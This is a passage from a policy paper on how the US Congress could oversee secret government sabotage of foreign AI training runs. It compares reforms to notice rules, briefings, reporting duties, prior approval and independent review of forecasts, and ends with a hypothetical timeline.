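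None of this legally commits the President to act, but refusing has become harder because the President has publicly set a red line, the tools are ready and the lawyers have given their approval. A legislator who learns of the plan that afternoon has to argue against something officials have spent two years preparing.

An investigator would do better to start with the list of warning signs than with the President's signature, because the President probably followed the advice of every agency involved. The investigator could ask who wrote the list, whether anyone outside the intelligence agencies reviewed it, and how many earlier training runs would have matched it. If most large runs of the previous two years would have matched, including American ones, the judgment on day 20 was little evidence that this run was unusually dangerous.

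## Ways to strengthen oversight of AI sabotage

Congress could fix some of these weaknesses by passing laws and others by changing its committees' rules. Several of the ideas come from old disputes over other secret programs. Two newer ones come from lawyers concerned with the American government's use of AI, and they need adapting to cover sabotage of AI that others are building.

### The bills before Congress in 2026

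Congress usually amends covert action law through the annual intelligence authorization act. The Senate Intelligence Committee approved its version for 2027, S. 4615, in May 2026 by 14 votes to 3. The committee's section-by-section explanation describes no change to findings, the Gang of Eight or the deadlines for notice. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved its own bill in July. Its summary of the bill also lists no change to findings or notice, but includes a ban on concealing financial information from the intelligence committees, which could help members trace money for sabotage.

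S. 4615 treats the sabotage of AI mainly as a threat to American companies. Under the text published by the U.S. Congress, the NSA would test ways to warn some American developers when foreigners try to "sabotage or otherwise clandestinely degrade" their systems.

Section 613 of the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) applies more directly to sabotage by the United States. It would bar an intelligence agency from supporting a "nongovernmental" hacking operation unless the agency supervised it or the President had authorized it. The bill defines a nongovernmental entity as any entity outside the US government. Read literally, that definition includes an allied intelligence service, so American officials who helped Britain attack the developer's network might need the President's authorization. The drafters probably had only private hackers in mind. Section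 613 also would not require anyone to tell Congress about the authorization.

The bill would also end Senate confirmation for the CIA's general counsel and the Director of National Intelligence's top lawyer. Much of what the public knows about how CIA lawyers interpret covert action law comes from nominees' answers to senators. Senator Ron Wyden, who voted against the bill, called it a "dramatic retreat" from congressional oversight.

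The House Armed Services Committee approved its 2027 defense bill 44 to 12 on June 4, according to MeriTalk. The Senate version would create an under secretary of defense for cyber, information and networks, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee. An amendment in the House committee's *FY27 ISO EN BLOC 1* proposed a study of whether colonels could approve tactical information operations. Neither the new position nor the study would change what Cyber Command must report, and the amendment might eventually make some approvals harder for Congress to see.

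Any of these bills that Congress does not pass before January 2027 will lapse, and the new Democratic majorities will write the next ones.

### Earlier notice to the full committees

Congress could abolish restricted notice and require that every finding go to all 44 committee members. In 2009, a veto threat helped defeat the House committee's attempt to take control of restricted notice. A milder law could keep the Gang of Eight but cut the 180-day period to 14 days and allow at most one renewal.

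Either change would improve oversight on the first two tests, because 40 more members would hear of operations while some could still be changed. The shorter period would not delay an attack, which could begin as soon as the eight leaders had received the finding. Either change would increase the risk of leaks. Defenders of restricted notice also argue that the eight can already take their concerns to the President or try to cut off funds, according to the Congressional Research Service. Critics reply that Presidents have overused restricted notice and given the eight too little information. A time limit has a precedent in the 180-day review that a President accepted in 2010, but a limit on renewals would be new.

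Informing more members does not guarantee a debate. In May 2026 Wyden proposed two amendments to the classified part of the intelligence bill because he had "deep concerns" about certain secret activities. The chairman ruled that Wyden had missed the deadline, and the committee upheld the ruling by nine votes to eight. Wyden could not recall another case in more than 25 years when the committee had refused to consider such an amendment. The committee could change its rules to guarantee a closed debate whenever several members questioned a covert action. This change would not require a law or disclose secrets to anyone else.

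### Advisers for the Gang of Eight

At a restricted briefing, legislators have to judge a technical forecast without help. Congress could entitle each of the eight legislators to bring a lawyer and a technical adviser, both with security clearances, and to keep notes in a secure room. In the example case, an adviser could ask how often analysts had correctly predicted a model's abilities when its training was one-sixth complete.

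This would mainly help with the third test, because officials would find a well-informed objection harder to dismiss. Sixteen more people would learn the secret, or four if each party's leaders shared a lawyer and an adviser.

The committees might not need a new law. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 1980 oversight law directed them to establish "such procedures as may be necessary" to carry it out. They cannot force officials to speak in front of staff, but they could bargain by withholding money for the CIA's contingency reserve. The executive branch would again object that more people could leak the plan. But Congress created these briefings partly to "share the President's burden on difficult decisions", and members can hardly do that if they may not consult anyone who understands the subject.

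### One reporting rule for spies and soldiers

The President can currently change which committees learn of an attack, and when, by assigning it to Cyber Command instead of the CIA. A single rule could cover any secret US operation to disable or degrade a foreign AI project outside acknowledged hostilities. It would require whoever carries out the operation to notify both the intelligence and armed services committees in writing before it begins.

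The rule would improve the first two tests. The Pentagon could no longer attack first and report two days later, but sending a notice would probably take only hours. The greater problem is that far more people would know. Congress could limit their number by notifying only the chairs and senior minority members of the four committees, much as Chesney suggested for dangerous military operations.

A reporting rule could start from the definition in Section 613 of S. 4615, which defines an offensive cyber operation by its effect on somebody else's computers and includes "any associated preparatory action". The rule could then cover access that an agency obtained months before an attack. But Congress would have to narrow the definition, or the rule might also cover a great deal of ordinary spying.

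Brecher's argument for treating cyberattacks as covert action by default supports such a rule, while Wall and Watford want the armed services committees to supervise military operations. Those committees helped defeat a similar change in 2003, but they also want to be informed. Leaders of the House Armed Services Committee sponsored the bill for 48-hour notice of sensitive cyber operations described in Defense Daily's *Cyber Bills Introduced In House For DoD Oversight, Offensive Operations*. A rule that added the intelligence committees without excluding the armed services committees would therefore have the best chance of passing.

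The committees already cooperate to some extent on space. The Senate Intelligence Committee complains that barriers between secret military and intelligence programs "impede oversight", but it values the defense committees' support for its access to selected military programs. It also holds an annual briefing with the heads of the Space Force and the agency that runs spy satellites. The committees could arrange a similar briefing on preparations to attack AI projects.

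### Deeks's framework for the government's own AI

Deeks worried about a different danger, that an American agency might deploy an unsafe or badly planned AI system and damage US foreign policy or provoke retaliation. Deeks proposed a law modeled on the covert action statute. It would cover AI tools that pose a significant risk of loss of life, or whose exposure could foreseeably do serious damage to diplomatic or military relations. Examples include systems that could start an armed conflict on their own or lead directly to decisions to detain people.

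Before an agency could use such a tool, the President would have to sign an "AI Determination". It would describe the tool and name the agencies allowed to use it. The President would also have to conclude that using the tool was lawful and necessary for national security, and that the benefits outweighed the risks. Certain congressional committees would learn of the determination soon afterward, and the President would keep them informed of significant failures and changes. If this took too much of the President's time, Deeks would let Cabinet officials sign for their own agencies.

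Overseeing a government's use of AI is a separate problem from overseeing its attacks on AI that others build. If human operators sabotaged the training run with ordinary malicious software, Deeks's law would not apply. If the NSA told an autonomous AI agent to do it, the President might need both a finding for the operation and a determination for the agent. The committees could learn a lot about the agent's reliability and still not know whether the foreign model was dangerous. Similarly, Section 705 of S. 4615 would require reports on novel uses of AI before intelligence agencies deploy them, but not on foreign AI projects they plan to attack.

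Parts of Deeks's framework could still improve the law on sabotage. A determination under the framework requires the President to weigh benefits against risks, which a covert action finding does not. A determination also covers a tool that may remain in use for years, so a similar document for sabotage tools would inform Congress before anyone chose a target.

### Reporting the deterrence policy

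Congress could require a yearly classified report on any policy of threatening rival AI projects, along with a public summary. The report would list the signs that make a project a target and the number of foreign training runs that had shown them in the past year. It would also describe any private warnings American officials had given foreign governments.

Such a report would improve the first two tests for the decisions officials make long before an attack, and no operation would have to wait for it. But if the list of signs leaked, a developer could stay just below the threshold or discover how the United States was watching it. Officials could reduce this risk by publishing the general threshold and keeping the technical measurements secret. Supporters of MAIM want rivals to know where the red lines are, so they have little reason to hide them from Congress.

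The executive branch might object that the report would draw legislators into war planning. Congress could respond by asking only about the circumstances in which the government would consider an attack, not how it would carry one out. The report could also become a formality. Congress already demands so many reports that one section of S. 4615 would cut back requirements under eighteen headings. Officials would take this report more seriously if the next year's money for sabotage tools depended on it.

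### Approval by Congress in advance

A stronger reform would forbid secret sabotage of foreign AI unless Congress had approved that class of operation. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026), from the Institute for Law and AI, a research organization, offers a possible model. The paper concerns AI that the government itself uses, which O'Keefe worries could replace soldiers and civil servants who might resist an abusive order.

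Under O'Keefe's plan, Congress would ban AI by default from certain "Protected Use Cases", such as criminal investigations and domestic military deployments. To use a system for one of these purposes, the President would submit a detailed proposal with test results and safeguards, and Congress would vote on it as an ordinary bill. Congress could set an end date or make the approval void if an agency broke its conditions. It would approve testing, development and some lower-risk systems in advance. Officials who deliberately broke the ban, and companies that deliberately helped them, could face civil and criminal penalties.

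O'Keefe argues that prior approval matters most where later remedies are limited, and no court can restore a ruined training run. That argument applies to sabotage that people carry out, although O'Keefe's concern about obedient machines does not. Congress could, for example, authorize operations against state-backed frontier training runs in named countries for two years, while forbidding physical damage and any attack on machines in friendly countries. The President would still choose each target, sign a finding and notify the committees. In the example case, this law would have put the rented machines off limits before analysts knew the developer was using them.

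This would improve the third test more than any other reform. The requirement would not delay an attack if Congress had already approved the right class of operation. Otherwise the President would need a new law, and the training run might well finish before it passed. O'Keefe accepts that congressional gridlock is a serious objection but expects the alternative to be worse. In the case of sabotage, gridlock would prevent the attack. Supporters of MAIM would see that as a gap in deterrence, while its critics might welcome it. An emergency exception would narrow the gap, though Presidents could come to rely on it.

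If the United States has already threatened to sabotage AI projects, a vote in Congress would not give away its willingness to do so. Congress could put the sensitive details in the classified part of the intelligence act.

Congress rejected this kind of control in 1980, and since the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling it cannot give the intelligence committees a veto. It would have to pass a law, which the President might veto. Vague wording would also be dangerous, because later Presidents could use it to justify attacks that Congress never considered.

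Members of Congress would need technical help to write sensible limits. O'Keefe proposes a Congressional AI Research Office with separate staff for each party, some shared nonpartisan staff, and secure computers for classified work. The office could also supply advisers to the Gang of Eight.

### A second opinion on the forecast

When a finding depends on a prediction about a foreign AI system, Congress could require a separate group of analysts to review the prediction, and require the President to send both assessments to the committees. A critical review might lead the President to cancel the attack. If the attack went ahead, the review would improve the fourth test by giving investigators a record of the doubts raised at the time.

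The Senate Intelligence Committee wants the National Intelligence Council, which produces joint estimates for the intelligence agencies, to assess the risks at least 90 days before the government licenses an export of advanced AI technology or enters an AI agreement with a foreign government. A treaty with China not to sabotage each other's training runs would therefore require an intelligence assessment at least 90 days beforehand, while the President could order the sabotage of a Chinese run on the day of signing a finding.

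In the example case, the President has ten days to decide, so a 90-day review would come too late, but a second team could probably produce a short assessment in seven days. The executive branch could object that this would delay an urgent operation and reveal it to more people. Congress could let the review happen after the attack in a real emergency, and the reviewers would not need to know how the CIA planned to damage the model.

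The Pentagon could add a similar review to its procedures for military operations. The 2026 defense act already requires Cyber Command's commander to establish planning processes, according to the Congressional Research Service.

S. 4615 would also write the intelligence agencies' existing standards for analysis into law, but good analysis does not help if leaders ignore it. In comments attached to the committee's report, Senator Michael Bennet complained that senior officials had apparently discounted American assessments of how a war with Iran would go when these conflicted with Israel's more optimistic projections.

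### Publication after a delay

The Church Committee's records became eligible for public release in October 2026, half a century after its investigation. The Senate Intelligence Committee wants the CIA to prioritize declassifying them and to use AI to speed up the work. Fifty years is too long if the purpose is to make officials answer for their decisions, since many of those officials will be dead by then.

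Congress could require the government to publish the main facts of any sabotage of a foreign AI project after ten years. The President could postpone publication by identifying a specific continuing harm. Officials would also have to publish any later evidence of whether the forecast was right. This would improve oversight on the fourth test without slowing an operation, but it would come too late to influence the decision to carry one out.

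The executive branch would probably object that publication could expose intelligence methods, embarrass a friendly government or invite retaliation. Allies might also share less information if they expected it to become public. Publishing only a yearly count of operations, without names or places, would carry much less risk and would at least show whether the government had acted on its threat of sabotage.

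If Congress guarantees publication after ten years, it should specify that scheduled publication does not count as acknowledgment. Otherwise, lawyers who accept Combe's view that a planned later acknowledgment takes an operation outside covert action law could argue that the guarantee removes the need for a finding.

### The constitutional objection

A President could object to most of these reforms by arguing that the Constitution puts the President in charge of secret operations abroad. This objection would be strongest against a ban on unapproved sabotage, particularly if the President thought an attack on the United States was close. It would be much weaker against conditions on spending, because the Constitution gives Congress control of public money. Committees can change their own debating rules without the President's consent.

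Requiring earlier notice falls between these cases. Presidents have signed laws requiring notice while claiming a right to withhold it in rare circumstances, so a new deadline would probably leave that dispute unresolved but still govern most operations. The Congressional Research Service observes that flexible rules work better when the two branches trust each other, and that legislators want more precise rules when that trust is missing. The complaints about Venezuela suggest that many legislators now have good reason to want precise rules.

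### Two reforms in the example case

The table compares present law with a 14-day limit on restricted notice plus a second opinion on the forecast. In this hypothetical, the President signs a finding on day 30 and tells only the Gang of Eight.

| Day | Present law | With both reforms |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Analysts judge the training run dangerous | A separate team starts to review the judgment |
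| 27 | No outside review is required | The President receives the second assessment |
| 30 | The Gang of Eight receives the finding | The Gang of Eight receives the finding and both assessments |
| 44 | The other 40 members have only a general description | All 44 members receive the finding and both assessments, unless the President renews the restriction |
| 58 | The restriction continues | Any renewed restriction ends |
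| 120 | The run ends, and 40 members still lack the finding | The run ends, and all 44 members can compare the result with both assessments |
| 210 | The President can renew the restriction | No restriction remains |

The President could still order the attack on day 30. But if the second team reported on day 27 that earlier, harmless models had shown the same warning signs, the President would have that report before deciding. The 40 other members would have 76 days left to object, or 62 if the President renewed the restriction.

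Earlier notice would do little if the CIA destroyed the run's data on day 31, since most members would not learn of the attack for at least another 13 days. The second opinion would still help, because it would arrive before the attack. Neither reform would apply if the President gave the job to Cyber Command under section 394, because both depend on a finding. To close that gap, Congress would also have to adopt a single reporting rule and extend the second opinion to military operations.
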